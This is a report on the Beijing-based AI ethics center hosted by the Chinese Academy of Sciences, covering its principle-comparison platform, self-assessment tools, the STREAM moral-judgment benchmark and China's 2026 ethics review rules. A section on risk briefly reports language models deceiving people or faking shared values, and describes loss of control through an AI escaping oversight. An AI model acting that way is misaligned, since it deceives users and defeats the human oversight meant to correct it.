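# The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences: Research, Tools and Reports

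## What the center is and which work is its own

The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance is a research group in Beijing that studies the risks of artificial intelligence and how societies try to manage them. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences hosts it, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the institute, directs it. Its researchers compare AI principles, published lists of values or rules for developing and using AI, such as fairness, privacy and safety. They also build tools for assessing AI systems, survey opinion in China and write policy papers with foreign partners. In addition, they score countries on AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions, standards and practices that steer AI and limit its risks.

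Much of this work carries the names of several institutions. Zeng runs at least four other bodies, and many of the same people work in them, so attributing work to the center itself takes some care.

### The host institute and the founding date

The Chinese Academy of Sciences dates from 1949 and answers to the State Council, China's cabinet. It is the country's highest academic institution in science and technology and also advises the state. In its profile *Who We Are*, the Academy counts more than 100 research institutes, three universities and, as of July 2026, 888 members. The center is an ethics group within one of those institutes, the Institute of Automation. This is an engineering institute whose fields are robotics, pattern recognition and control theory, according to MDWiki's *Institute of Automation*. Zeng's laboratory there describes a longer path from automation to information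 technology and eventually to "Intelligence Science" in BrainCog Lab's *Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab*.

It is unclear when the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance began. Its self-description gives no founding date, and BrainCog Lab's profile *Yi Zeng* calls him the center's founding director without giving a year. The oldest dated trace is a post on the center's site, *The Official Launch of ChinUK Centre for AI Ethics and Governance* (2019), dated 12 November. But that post announces a different body, a China-UK research centre that Zeng set up with the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price, and the site could include posts older than the center itself.

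Zeng's older biographies suggest that the center started later. The Berggruen Institute's *Yi Zeng*, a page about its 2018 to 2020 fellow, lists him as director of the similarly named Research Center on AI Ethics and Governance at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is a separate organization. An older BrainCog Lab list of his posts includes a Research Center for AI Ethics and Sustainable Development at that same academy, but not the Institute of Automation's center. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Yi Zeng* lists largely the same directorships. That biography dates from 2020 or later, because it mentions his seat in a UNESCO expert group, which BrainCog Lab's *Advisory and Working Groups* dates to 2020.

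The center existed under its present name by about the end of 2022. Yang's *Ethical A.I. in China*, a set of slides whose latest entry is from November 2022, lists it among the country's academic efforts in AI governance and names Zeng as its leader. A start between 2020 and 2022 fits the evidence best, but that range is inferred from what old biographies leave out, and the sources do not settle the date.

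### Aim and research plans

The center states its aim as "ensuring AI develops for humanity and ecology good". It expects countries to face some shared problems with AI and some very different ones, depending on their societies, and it wants to bring together social and technical research from different places. This aim is based on the idea of a "sustainable symbiotic society", the center's term for a future in which humans, other living things and advanced AI live together. The idea assumes quite a lot about what AI will become. The center's home page includes a set of principles on symbiosis between natural life and "Living AI".

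It lists three plans for research:

- linking, synthesizing and analyzing ethical principles for AI, robotics and autonomous systems from around the world;
- developing governance platforms that help people who build AI to avoid technical and ethical risks;
- creating AI models and applications that are themselves ethical, which for the center means safe, unlikely to do harm and in line with "commonly accepted morality".

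The comparison of principles is the oldest of these. BrainCog Lab's *Research Interests* dates Linking AI Principles, an online platform for comparing them, from October 2018, which may well be before the center had its name. Zeng's reason for the project was that no single list of principles can cover every situation, so it is worth knowing how far the lists share values and where they fill each other's gaps. The plan to build ethical AI depends on how much they share, because a machine can follow a commonly accepted morality only if one exists. If published principles shared little beyond their headings, engineers would have to decide whose morality to build in.

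None of the three plans includes opinion surveys, country scores or position papers. The center says the list is not exhaustive, but a good part of its output has clearly developed outside it.

### Staff and funding

Zeng is the most frequent author, and he is close to the institutions that write rules for AI. Since 2019 he has belonged to the World Health Organization's expert group on AI in health and the Chinese science ministry's national governance committee for new-generation AI. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* also lists a seat on the United Nations' high-level advisory body on AI. He helped write the national committee's governance principles of 2019 and its ethical norms of 2021. These ties matter most for the country scores. Zeng's team evaluates China among other countries, partly on the basis of policy documents, and he helped write some of those documents. The scores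 may still be sound, but his involvement is a good reason to examine how the team produced them.

The center's *Team* page lists seven research fellows, all from the Institute of Automation, four of whom are research engineers. It also lists seven student fellows and five collaborating fellows at universities in Munich, Cambridge, Eindhoven and Pretoria. Three of the research fellows have repeatedly co-written work with Zeng. Enmeng Lu and Cunqing Huangfu wrote the first paper on Linking AI Principles with him in 2019. Lu and Kang Sun worked with him on principles for AI and children in 2020, a declaration about brain-computer interfaces in 2021, and a paper about catastrophic risks.

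Less is known about the center's funding. The best evidence comes from one project, the AGILE Index, which scores countries on AI governance. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, acknowledge a grant from the National Science and Technology Major Project of China (number 2022ZD0116202) and support from the Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission, both public funders. The report gives no amounts, and because four institutions issued it together, the funding note does not show what the center itself received or how it is funded from year to year.

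### The other bodies Zeng directs

The Brain-inspired Cognitive AI Lab (BrainCog Lab) has worked since June 2013 towards artificial general intelligence (AI with general abilities at or above the human level) modelled on the brain. The Center for Long-term AI, whose founding director is Zeng according to UNIDIR's *Yi Zeng*, co-issued the AGILE Index 2025 and holds its copyright. City bureaus set up the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), a research and development institution, on 3 September 2024, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Beijing's economy and information technology bureau supervises it. The Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment has over 50 researchers. According to Beijing Normal University's *Laboratory Profile*, it is led by the Institute of Automation, with two universities as co-founders, and works on overseeing and controlling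 the most advanced AI models.

"Superalignment" is the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than humans to follow human intentions. It is a more speculative subject than privacy or bias, and a laboratory devoted to it is a slightly odd match for BrainCog Lab, whose long-term goal includes "conscious living AI". Zeng leads a group trying to build general AI and several that study how to make it safe. He presumably sees these as one project, since the center's third plan is to build ethical AI as well as write rules for it.

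Beijing-AISI is easy to confuse with a national safety institute. When a Chinese association appeared as the country's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes, its member list included the Institute of Automation but not Beijing-AISI, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* pointed out.

### Which work counts as the center's

Authors' names don't reliably show which institution produced a work, because the same researcher can appear under different institutions. The center's team page lists Lu at the Institute of Automation, while the AGILE Index 2025 lists Lu at Beijing-AISI. The index also lists two of the center's student fellows, Xiaoyang Guo under the Key Laboratory and Ammar Younas under the Center for Long-term AI.

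A rule based on institutions works better. A piece of work counts as the center's if the center is named on it as an issuing body (one of the organizations that produced it) or presents the work as its own on its website. Work that only a sister body has signed is credited to that body, even when the center's staff wrote it.

The AGILE Index 2025 counts as the center's work because its title page lists the center as an issuing body, alongside the Center for Long-term AI, Beijing-AISI and the Key Laboratory. The center's share of the credit is hard to measure. None of the twelve researchers listed below Zeng has the center as a home institution. Three are at the Institute of Automation, and two of those, Huangfu and Zizhe Ruan, are research fellows of the center. "The center's index" is acceptable shorthand if readers keep the other three bodies in mind.

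By the same rule, *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is sister-body work, not the center's. It argues that humans and superintelligent AI should shape their values together. Five of the sixteen authors (Zeng, Lu, Sun, Dongcheng Zhao and Jinyu Fan) are on the center's team page, and the title uses the center's favorite phrase. But the paper lists BrainCog Lab, the Key Laboratory, Beijing-AISI, Long-term AI, some universities and a company as affiliations, and not the center. The paper is also missing from the center's list of publications, *Ethical Principles, Norms and Specifications*, but that is weak evidence, since the latest entries there are from 2022.

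That list covers texts that the center's scientists led or took an active part in, a much wider group than texts the center produced. It includes UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, with a note that Zeng was one member of the expert group. His participation does not make the recommendation the center's work. The list also includes the Beijing AI Principles of 2019, with Zeng as lead author. Because the center's founding date is in doubt, the principles are best described as earlier work led by the same director.

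Some texts belong to more than one institution. Zeng (2024) signs *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* first as director of Beijing-AISI and then as director of the center. The text is on the center's site with both positions listed, so it counts as the center's work, but it is equally Beijing-AISI's.

The Key Laboratory and Beijing-AISI are both recent and deal with the most advanced AI. If Zeng's group now publishes its superintelligence work under those names, this rule will make the center look more concerned with everyday problems than its staff are. Any count of how the center divides its attention between kinds of risk will have the same bias.

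### Present-day harms, catastrophic risk and existential risk

Present-day harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as privacy loss, biased decisions and disinformation. One text on the center's home page treats synthetic disinformation, such as fake news material made with generative AI, as a problem that has already arrived. Such harms seem to be growing. In the AGILE Index 2025, Zeng and colleagues found roughly twice as many documented AI incidents in 2024 as in 2023. About half of them concerned safety and security, human rights, or data governance. Some of the rise could come from closer attention, however, because the count includes only incidents that somebody reported.

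Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a society or of humanity. The standard example is loss of control, where a very capable system escapes human oversight, acts against human values and does irreversible damage. The center's researchers have used the term broadly, and their 2020 paper on catastrophic risks covered both COVID-19 and the long-term safety of artificial general intelligence.

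Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that concerns human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future. Humanity recovers from a global catastrophe like the COVID-19 pandemic, but it could not recover if a superintelligent system wiped it out. In the co-alignment paper, Zeng and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. They add that humans, unlike gorillas, have a chance to shape the more powerful party. Zeng also signed the Center for AI Safety's public statement on extinction risk from AI. He signed as director of BrainCog Lab, so the signature is evidence of his own view and does not commit the center he leads at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

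The division between present and future harms is less clear than these definitions suggest. Zeng and colleagues cite cases in which current language models have deceived people or only pretended to share the values their developers wanted. A model that misleads a user today usually does a small harm. The co-alignment paper discusses the danger of the same behavior in a system that humans could no longer correct, so a single finding about deception can be evidence of both a present harm and a future risk.

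## Comparing the texts of AI principles

Most AI principles are fairly recent. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) mapped 84 documents containing such principles or guidelines and found that 88% had come out after 2016. China Daily's *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024) links the start of this wave to AlphaGo, a program that beat the world champion at the board game Go in 2016. In the same year, the IEEE, an international association of engineers, proposed guidance called Ethically Aligned Design. The Asilomar AI Principles followed in 2017.

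A famous game explains at most part of why organizations published AI principles. Jobin and colleagues describe how governments and international organizations responded to fears about lost jobs, misuse and bias by appointing expert committees, often to draft policy documents. Companies may have had their own reasons, since critics suspected them of using voluntary principles to escape regulation. Such texts also commit their publishers to very little. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 200 of them and found that most were generic and had no legal force.

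By 2018, AI developers could choose among dozens of similar lists of principles from organizations with very different interests. Zeng's group built Linking AI Principles (LAIP) to find out how far such lists agree, differ and complete each other, as the center explains on its page *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*. The center isn't a neutral observer, since the platform also aims to promote AI principles. On its *Projects* page, where it lists this aim, the center says that linking the principles is for "Optimizing Symbiosis", its phrase for a good shared life between humans and AI.

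### How the 2018 comparison worked

Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) compared 27 documents in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*. The paper dates from December 2018, though the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists it under 2019. They included texts on the general governance of AI, usually itemized ones, and excluded technical standards and older principles for robots. They don't describe how they searched, so it is hard to know how well the 27 represent the principles published by then.

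They sorted the documents by publisher:

- 13 from academia, non-profits and non-governmental organizations, including the Asilomar principles, the Montreal Declaration and the guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence;
- 4 from governments, of which two came from one Japanese ministry, one from the UK House of Lords and one from a European ethics advisory group;
- 10 from industry, including Google, Microsoft, IBM, SAP and Sony.

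Some of these classifications are debatable. The non-profit group includes the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, and the industry group includes OpenAI, which then called itself a non-profit research company. The groups are so small that moving one or two documents could change the averages.

The team extracted the text that made each document's main points, usually the titles of the principles plus enough explanation to make them understandable. They then chose ten topics, and a list of keywords for each, by hand. The topics were humanity, collaboration, sharing, fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety, accountability and AGI/ASI (artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence). The keywords for fairness included "justice", "bias" and "discrimination", while those for AGI/ASI were only "AGI" and two spellings of "superintelligence".

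Two drafters may use different words for the same idea, so the team expanded the lists with word2vec. This method turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, based on the words that usually surround it. Words that people use in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. The team used vectors that Google had trained on news, and compared them by cosine similarity:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

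Here u and v are the vectors of two words. A value of 1 means that they point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. For each keyword, the team ranked other words by similarity and kept only those above the first word that clearly meant something else. For "fairness", they kept "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness". The team also added some phrases with similar meanings.

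Zeng and colleagues found many more topics in the documents with the expanded word lists, and took this as a sign of greater accuracy. They may be right, but adding words to a list can never reduce the number of topics found, so the increase alone doesn't show that the new matches were accurate.

A document counts as covering a topic if it contains any term on that topic's list, and its topic coverage is the number of covered topics divided by ten. A passing mention of privacy therefore counts as much as a long discussion. The team also ranked documents by how many of the keywords they covered, which gives more credit for detail. Neither score measures whether a document supports or rejects an idea.

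The online platform offers comparison at three levels:

- **Keyword:** a user searches for a term and finds principles that contain it or words close to it in meaning.
- **Topic:** a user sees which subjects each document covers.
- **Paragraph:** a user looks up a passage and gets a list of principles with similar meanings.

The paragraph search comes closest to comparing what the drafters meant. But the main findings of the 2018 paper come from counting words.

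### What the counts showed

Zeng and colleagues published their counts as charts without a table of figures, so it is easier to report which counts were higher than to give percentages. One of the 27 documents covered all ten topics. SAP's principles ranked tenth by keywords but joint fourteenth by topics, because they discuss collaboration, fairness, privacy and safety at length and seem to leave out sharing, accountability and AGI. The Harmonious AI Principles, by contrast, covered eight topics in little detail.

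Most of the documents did not deal with AGI or superintelligence. This finding probably doesn't depend on LAIP's choice of keywords. According to Corrêa and colleagues, Thilo Hagendorff's separate review of 21 guidelines also found a lack of discussion of long-term risks.

Jobin and colleagues, who studied a larger set of 84 documents, found justice or fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, and privacy in 47. Their category of avoiding harm includes safety and security.

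LAIP also showed differences between kinds of publisher. Companies mentioned collaboration more often than the other groups did, and privacy and security less often. Governments mentioned security more, and accountability significantly less than academic and non-profit bodies did. Zeng and colleagues suggest that companies avoid privacy and security because these are sensitive issues for them. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The government group has only four documents, two of them from the same ministry. Three groups and ten topics also allow thirty comparisons, and at the team's 5% threshold, one or two would look significant by chance even if the groups didn't differ. The paper doesn't mention a correction for this.

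Based on their analysis, the authors recommended that academia and industry pay more attention to safety and that future principles include plans for AGI and superintelligence. They also called for a move from "human-centered" to "harmonious" principles, which would treat future AI as a living cognitive system alongside people.

The advice about AGI follows fairly directly from the counts, but the advice about safety is harder to justify. Zeng and colleagues warn that low coverage may only reflect a different emphasis, yet they conclude that many AI companies have not taken safety seriously. Their call for harmonious principles doesn't follow from the counts. The Harmonious AI Principles, one of the 27 documents, were hosted on the web server of their own institute, the Institute of Automation.

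The list of topics also suggests what the group's priorities were. In 2018 the researchers treated AGI as a topic equal to privacy or fairness, although most of the principles they collected did not mention it.

### From 27 documents to 90

The collection grew quickly. In the slide set *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, Zeng counted at least 76 proposals worldwide by the end of October 2020. In February 2022, the center announced in *Supporting the Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics* that it had added UNESCO's recommendation to the platform's comparison matrix. Corrêa and colleagues found 90 documents on LAIP when they used it as one of two main sources for their review. That is the latest firm figure, and the platform may well have grown since.

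According to Zeng's slides, no proposal covered more than 70% of the "finer topics", whereas in the 2018 paper, published two years earlier, one document covered all ten broad topics. The results are compatible because ten broad topics are much easier to cover than a longer list of narrow ones. A researcher can therefore make the same documents look complete or incomplete by changing the size of the categories.

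Zeng concluded that the proposals complete each other and should not compete. Treating them this way works well where one list omits what another includes, but less well where the drafters disagree. In an example from the 2018 paper, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence envisaged that an AI could become "a member or a quasi-member of society" if it followed the organization's guidelines. The IEEE wanted AI to remain subordinate to human judgment, without rights equal to human rights for the foreseeable future. Anyone combining the two would have to decide what status an AI can have.

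### Two documents with the same score

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) were among the original 27 documents. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* came out in May 2019. A search of the full texts for LAIP's keywords and their close variants finds all ten topics in both documents. This is perhaps unsurprising for the Beijing text, because Zeng, its lead drafter, had helped choose the topics a few months earlier.

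The two texts differ a lot on fairness. Under the Beijing principles, developers should make systems as fair as possible and reduce discrimination and bias. The Asilomar text contains the word "fair" once, in a research question about updating legal systems, so a word count would mark fairness as covered even though none of the 23 principles deals directly with biased AI.

The Asilomar AI Principles are more demanding on privacy than the Beijing AI Principles. They state that people should have the right to access, manage and control the data they generate, and that the use of personal data must not unreasonably curtail liberty. The Beijing principles include privacy in a list of things that AI research should "sufficiently" respect, but they go further on procedure, with a separate principle on informed consent that calls for ways to revoke data and services.

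The difference matters most for superintelligence. Under the Asilomar principles, developers should build it only to serve ethical ideals that many people hold and to benefit everyone, not just one country or organization. They also call for planning against catastrophic and existential risks. The Beijing principles encourage continuous research into the risks of AGI and superintelligence, as well as "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial, but they set no such condition on development and don't mention existential risk. LAIP's scoring rule gives each document one point for AGI/ASI, although restricting a technology is a much stronger step than encouraging people to study it.

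### The claim that cultures converge

In 2025 Ammar Younas used LAIP data to argue that AI ethics already converges deeply across cultures. Younas is one of the center's student fellows and, according to the website *AI Governance, Technology Law & Cross-Cultural Ethics*, is now a research fellow at Beijing-AISI and directs a Center for Cultural Governance there. Younas was the sole author, so the argument is not necessarily the center's position.

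Younas sees culture as a source of shared ethics, while many other writers treat it as an obstacle. In this view, people create ethical values together when cultures meet, and global AI ethics is like a mosaic that is still taking shape. Younas supports the argument by discussing how cultures interpret the arrival of powerful new species and by drawing on the study of principles on LAIP. Younas finds those principles coherent across cultures on subjects ranging from fairness and transparency to dignity and long-term responsibility.

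There is decent evidence for a modest version of this claim. Jobin and colleagues read their documents by hand and found five principles in more than half of them: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) reported that privacy, transparency and trust consistently appear in national strategies. UNESCO's recommendation is arguably better evidence than any word count, because all 193 member states agreed to one text. Vague wording can make such a text easier to accept, but governments at least agree on many of the subjects that principles should address.

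Concluding that cultures converge would require a broader sample. Of the original 27 documents, four came from Japan and one from China. The rest came from North America, Europe or international bodies, and none came from an African or South American country. The imbalance persisted when Corrêa and colleagues combined LAIP's 90 documents with a second inventory and their own searches. South America, Africa and Oceania together supplied less than 4.5% of their 200 documents. The team could read only a few languages, mostly European, which probably made the gap look larger than it is.

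The documents also aren't independent of each other. Zeng contributed to the Beijing principles, China's national principles and UNESCO's recommendation, so some of the similarity between those three texts may be due to a shared author.

The claim seems weakest on dignity and long-term responsibility. Jobin and colleagues found dignity in only 13 of their 84 documents, and Zeng and colleagues found that most principles did not address AGI. Younas used a later version of LAIP, which may give different results, but without a new count, these earlier findings make deep convergence on either subject doubtful.

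### How the categories shape the result

LAIP and the mapping by Jobin and colleagues cover much of the same ground but divide it differently. The table matches their categories approximately.

| Subject | LAIP topic | Principle in Jobin and colleagues | Documents out of 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness about AI | Transparency | Transparency | 73 |
| Equal treatment and access | Fairness; sharing | Justice and fairness | 68 |
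| Avoiding harm | Safety; security | Non-maleficence | 60 |
| Answering for outcomes | Accountability | Responsibility | 60 |
| Personal information | Privacy | Privacy | 47 |
| Human good | Humanity | Beneficence; freedom and autonomy; dignity | 41; 34; 13 |
| Working together | Collaboration | No separate principle | – |
| AI at or above the human level | AGI/ASI | No separate principle | – |
| Further values | No separate topic | Trust; sustainability; solidarity | 28; 14; 6 |

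Dignity illustrates the effect. LAIP groups it with "beneficial" and "education" under humanity, so a document can cover that topic without mentioning dignity. Jobin and colleagues count dignity separately and find that it is rare. LAIP's ten topics also leave out sustainability and solidarity, on which the documents have little in common, and this makes the collection look more uniform.

Studies that rely on reading by hand also produce different results. Jobin and colleagues found privacy in 56% of their documents. Corrêa and colleagues report that Hagendorff found it in 77% of a smaller set and Jessica Fjeld's team in 97% of 36 prominent documents. The choice of documents probably explains much of this spread, along with differences in what counted as privacy.

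Translation makes Chinese texts harder to compare. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of China's national principles gives one heading as "Secure/safe and controllable", because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. LAIP treats these as two topics, so a translator who always chose "secure" would move a Chinese document from safety to security even though its drafters meant the same thing.

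### The same word with different meanings

Jobin and colleagues found that documents agree on the names of principles but differ substantially in how they interpret each principle, why they consider it important, whom it applies to and how people should carry it out. For example, some texts assign responsibility to developers and others to designers, institutions or industry, and they disagree about whether an AI itself could ever be accountable. Principles can also conflict. Developers may need larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, but giving people more control over their data makes such datasets harder to collect.

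*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) compares China's 2019 national principles with the guidelines of the European Union's expert group. Both include privacy. Fung and Etienne argue that in Europe privacy means protection from companies and the state, while the Chinese guidelines restrict companies and malicious actors but leave the state with full access to personal data. If they are right, this is a serious problem for any comparison of texts, because the difference is hardly visible in the wording. The Chinese privacy principle calls for limits on collecting and using personal information and doesn't mention an exception for the state, so a researcher would have to look at law and practice to find one.

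Fung and Etienne are less convincing on fairness, where the two documents are closer than they suggest. They describe the European text as concerned with individuals from particular groups, such as women or disabled people, and the Chinese text as concerned with upgrading industries and narrowing regional gaps. But in DigiChina's translation, the regional goals come under a separate heading, inclusivity and sharing. The fairness principle itself calls for eliminating bias and discrimination in data, algorithms and products, although the Chinese document also has wider economic aims.

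Closer reading seems to reduce the overlap. For *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), researchers hand-coded six international documents, including the UNESCO and OECD recommendations and the EU's AI Act. Of the 75 concepts they identified, 18, or about a quarter, appeared in all six documents, although the organizations that issued them have considerable overlap in membership.

Zeng and colleagues recognized the problem in 2018. They pointed out that "race" can refer to an arms race or to a person's race, which belong under different topics. They also noted that people want transparency for different reasons, sometimes to check that a decision was fair and sometimes to make a system safer and easier to control. The Asilomar principles separate these reasons, with one principle on explaining judicial decisions and another on finding out why a system caused harm. Most of the other documents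 emphasized one reason or mixed the two. Zeng and colleagues saw this partly as a sign that the topics are connected, which is reasonable, but it also means that a match on "transparency" can pair two quite different demands.

Younas instead argues that convergence doesn't require uniformity. Cultures can give a value different meanings and still understand and build on each other's views. This reasonably describes how ethical discussion works, but it makes the claim of deep convergence hard to test, because almost any pattern of shared words and different meanings would fit it. A stronger test would check whether principles from different cultures lead to the same decision in specific cases, such as whether police may use facial recognition in a public square.

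## Tools for checking AI systems and experiments in building ethical ones

The center's second research plan, governance platforms for people who build AI, is meant to help developers check whether a particular system meets the principles they have accepted. Its main product is AI Governance Online, a web service where project teams assess their own systems and receive an automated report. The ZhiShan GuangXing observatory invites the public to contribute ethical tests of large AI models. The third research plan, which is more ambitious, aims to build ethical behavior into the machines themselves.

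### AI Governance Online

The center offers the service to anyone working on AI research, projects, products or services. Users evaluate their own system for technical, ethical and social risks. They then receive an automated report on the system's governance status, with relevant cases and suggestions to help them decide what to do.

In February 2022 the center made UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics the core of the platform and linked it to principles from regional bodies, governments and non-governmental organizations. The center calls the platform a "self-regulation service" for industry, governments and the general public. UNESCO's text is a sensible base, but it isn't an outside standard for this group, because Zeng helped to draft it and later took part in the intergovernmental talks as a representative of China.

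The center's descriptions of the service don't include the questions or explain how answers turn into a rating, but the three kinds of risk suggest how an assessment might go. Suppose a company wants to install face recognition at a school gate so that pupils can enter without a card. Its engineers would probably fill in the form. Under technical risks, they might consider how often the camera mistakes one child for another and what happens if it fails while pupils are waiting to enter. Under ethical risks, they would consider whether parents and children have agreed and whether the system works less well for some groups. A social risk is that the school later uses the images for something else, such as monitoring attention in class. The report might then describe a similar system that caused trouble elsewhere and suggest keeping the cards as an alternative.

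Almost everything in this example is a present-day harm. The center says that AI should also benefit the environment, ecology and the future "human-AI symbiotic society", but a company selling school gates could probably not give a useful answer about the last of these.

Self-assessment is attractive mainly because it's cheap. A small company with no ethicist can do it early, while the design is still easy to change, and doesn't have to show its code to a competitor or regulator. A well-meaning team that hasn't thought about consent may need little more than a list of questions.

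The report can only be as accurate as the answers. If the engineers tested their camera on adults, they may honestly enter a low error rate that doesn't hold for eight-year-olds. A dishonest team can enter whatever produces a favorable report. The center doesn't mention any outside check on the answers.

World Privacy Forum's *Risky Analysis*, a report on AI governance tools that include self-assessment questionnaires, finds that these tools too often lack meaningful oversight and quality checks. It warns that incomplete or ineffective tools can create false confidence. For example, a reassuring report on a system at a school gate could itself do harm if the head teacher mistook it for an independent inspection and stopped asking questions.

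### Collecting moral judgments from the public

In June 2026 the center's projects page listed five platforms, but not the ZhiShan GuangXing observatory. It is unclear how the observatory's organizers judge the cases people send in, which models they have covered and whether they have published any results.

A similar platform, STREAM, is much better documented. *STREAM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the platform collects moral judgments from volunteers and compares them with the answers of large language models. The paper lists the center among its issuing bodies, so STREAM counts as the center's work. The platform shows how the group has run a crowdsourced test, though the observatory may work differently.

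Each STREAM case consists of a situation and an action. In one, a man called Heinz can't afford the medicine that would save his wife, so he breaks in and steals it. In another, a delivery man stops to put out a burning electric bicycle and delivers a meal very late. The cases come from several places:

- a language model receives a list of values and norms and writes situations in which someone follows or violates them, and staff then screen the results;
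- ethics experts write others, from classic dilemmas to everyday matters such as running a red light;
- users can submit their own, which appear after approval.

Volunteers label each action as moral, immoral, ambiguous or unrelated to morality. They also rate the strength of their judgment on a six-step scale and their certainty on a four-step scale. Of the few answers that Wang and colleagues print, those about the delivery man are all "moral", while those about Heinz include "moral", "immoral" and "ambiguous".

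By October 2023, 51 people had made 12,498 judgments, or about 245 each. To test AI models, the team chose 120 cases and used as its human standard the most common answer to each case among people in China aged 18 to 44 with at least a bachelor's degree. This group had made 1,062 judgments on those cases, or roughly nine per case. Twelve models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and several versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, then judged the same cases, each in five separate sessions.

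The team compared the models' most common answers with the human ones using Cramér's V, a statistic for data that fall into categories:

V = √( χ² / (n × (k − 1)) )

Here n is the number of cases, k is the number of answer categories, and χ² measures how far the pairs of answers differ from what chance would produce. V ranges from 0 (no connection) to 1. GPT-4 had the highest value at 0.637, followed by Claude 2 at 0.623.

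Cramér's V measures how well one set of answers predicts the other, so these figures don't mean that 64% and 62% of the answers matched. A model that swapped "moral" and "immoral" in every case would score a perfect 1. GPT-4 presumably didn't do this, but a simple count of matching answers would have been more informative. Wang and colleagues also report that every model differed considerably from the volunteers on some cases about which the volunteers were very certain. This seems more worrying, because those cases should be easy for a model.

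The team also measured consistency by counting how often each model repeated its most common answer over the five sessions. GPT-4 was fairly consistent and the others less so, and larger versions of the same model tended to be more consistent. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models lack stable moral values or a stable grasp of the cases, unlike people, whose judgments they consider very stable. But they don't report asking the volunteers the same question five times, so the claim about people is an assumption.

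When a model misunderstood a case or reached no clear conclusion, the team repeated the test until it got a usable answer. This makes the models look more decisive than they were, and anyone deploying a model would want to know how often it hedges or refuses. The models are also long out of date, so the scores are mainly useful as a demonstration of the method.

Crowdsourcing this kind of test is inexpensive, lets it grow as people send in new cases, and draws on ordinary users, who will think of situations that a philosopher wouldn't. STREAM also records age, gender, country, education and religion, so researchers could in principle compare groups instead of pooling everyone's answers.

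With 51 volunteers they can't do much of this yet. People who volunteer to judge moral cases online probably differ from those who don't, and those who judge the most cases have the most influence on the data. STREAM also ranks users by how many judgments they make, which rewards speed more than thought. Wang and colleagues call the data cross-cultural, but the only comparison they report uses young, well-educated people in China. The majority vote is also a problem in cases like Heinz's. If four people answer "moral", three "immoral" and two "ambiguous", the standard becomes "moral", and a model that answers "ambiguous" looks wrong even though its answer reflects the split in opinion fairly well.

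### Whether anyone uses the tools

There is little public evidence that anyone uses AI Governance Online or ZhiShan GuangXing. None of the ten posts on the center's home page in July 2026 reported users or results for either tool. The center still listed AI Governance Online among its projects in June 2026, which suggests that it hasn't formally ended the service.

STREAM clearly had users in 2023, but its effect on products is less clear. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could use its judgments to fine-tune a model, or to train a classifier that flags outputs that are immoral by a chosen group's values. They present both as future applications and don't report having built either.

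Without public reports of changes, outsiders can't judge whether the service works. It may still be useful, since a company could have changed its school gate after a private self-assessment without telling anyone. The center could easily help outsiders judge by publishing how many teams have completed an assessment, which risks they report most often and what some of them changed afterwards.

### Comparison with China's compulsory ethics review

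On 3 April 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued trial measures on AI ethics review, which took effect the same day. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that work on AI must set up ethics committees. Members must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. An organization without a suitable committee can pay an outside service center to do the review.

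The measures cover research, development and other AI activities in China that may pose ethical risks to matters such as human dignity, public order, health or the environment. A company developing face recognition for schoolchildren would probably have to apply. It is less clear whether a school that only buys the finished product would.

The company's application would describe the algorithm, the source of the data, the test methods, the funding and the people it expects to use the system on. It would also include a risk assessment and an emergency plan. In the general procedure, at least five committee members from different fields meet to consider the application, and the committee has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or reject it. Complex cases can take longer, and two members can decide on low-risk ones.

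The committee must look at six subjects, and most of them lead to fairly direct questions about the gate:

- **Human well-being:** Is saving a few minutes each morning worth collecting the faces of children?
- **Fairness:** How did the company choose its training data, and what has it done to prevent bias?
- **Controllability:** Can a guard overrule the system when it rejects a pupil?
- **Transparency:** Have the developers disclosed the system's purpose, workings and possible risks?
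- **Accountability:** Do the logs show what happened when something goes wrong?
- **Privacy:** How does the company protect the images when it collects, stores and uses them?

The agencies seem to have given privacy more weight as they drafted the measures. *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a draft translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists respect for intellectual property among its general principles but not privacy. The final list includes privacy and security and omits intellectual property.

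After approving a project, the committee normally reviews it again at least once a year, and it can suspend or stop the work if the risks change. This is the biggest practical difference from AI Governance Online, whose report a team can ignore.

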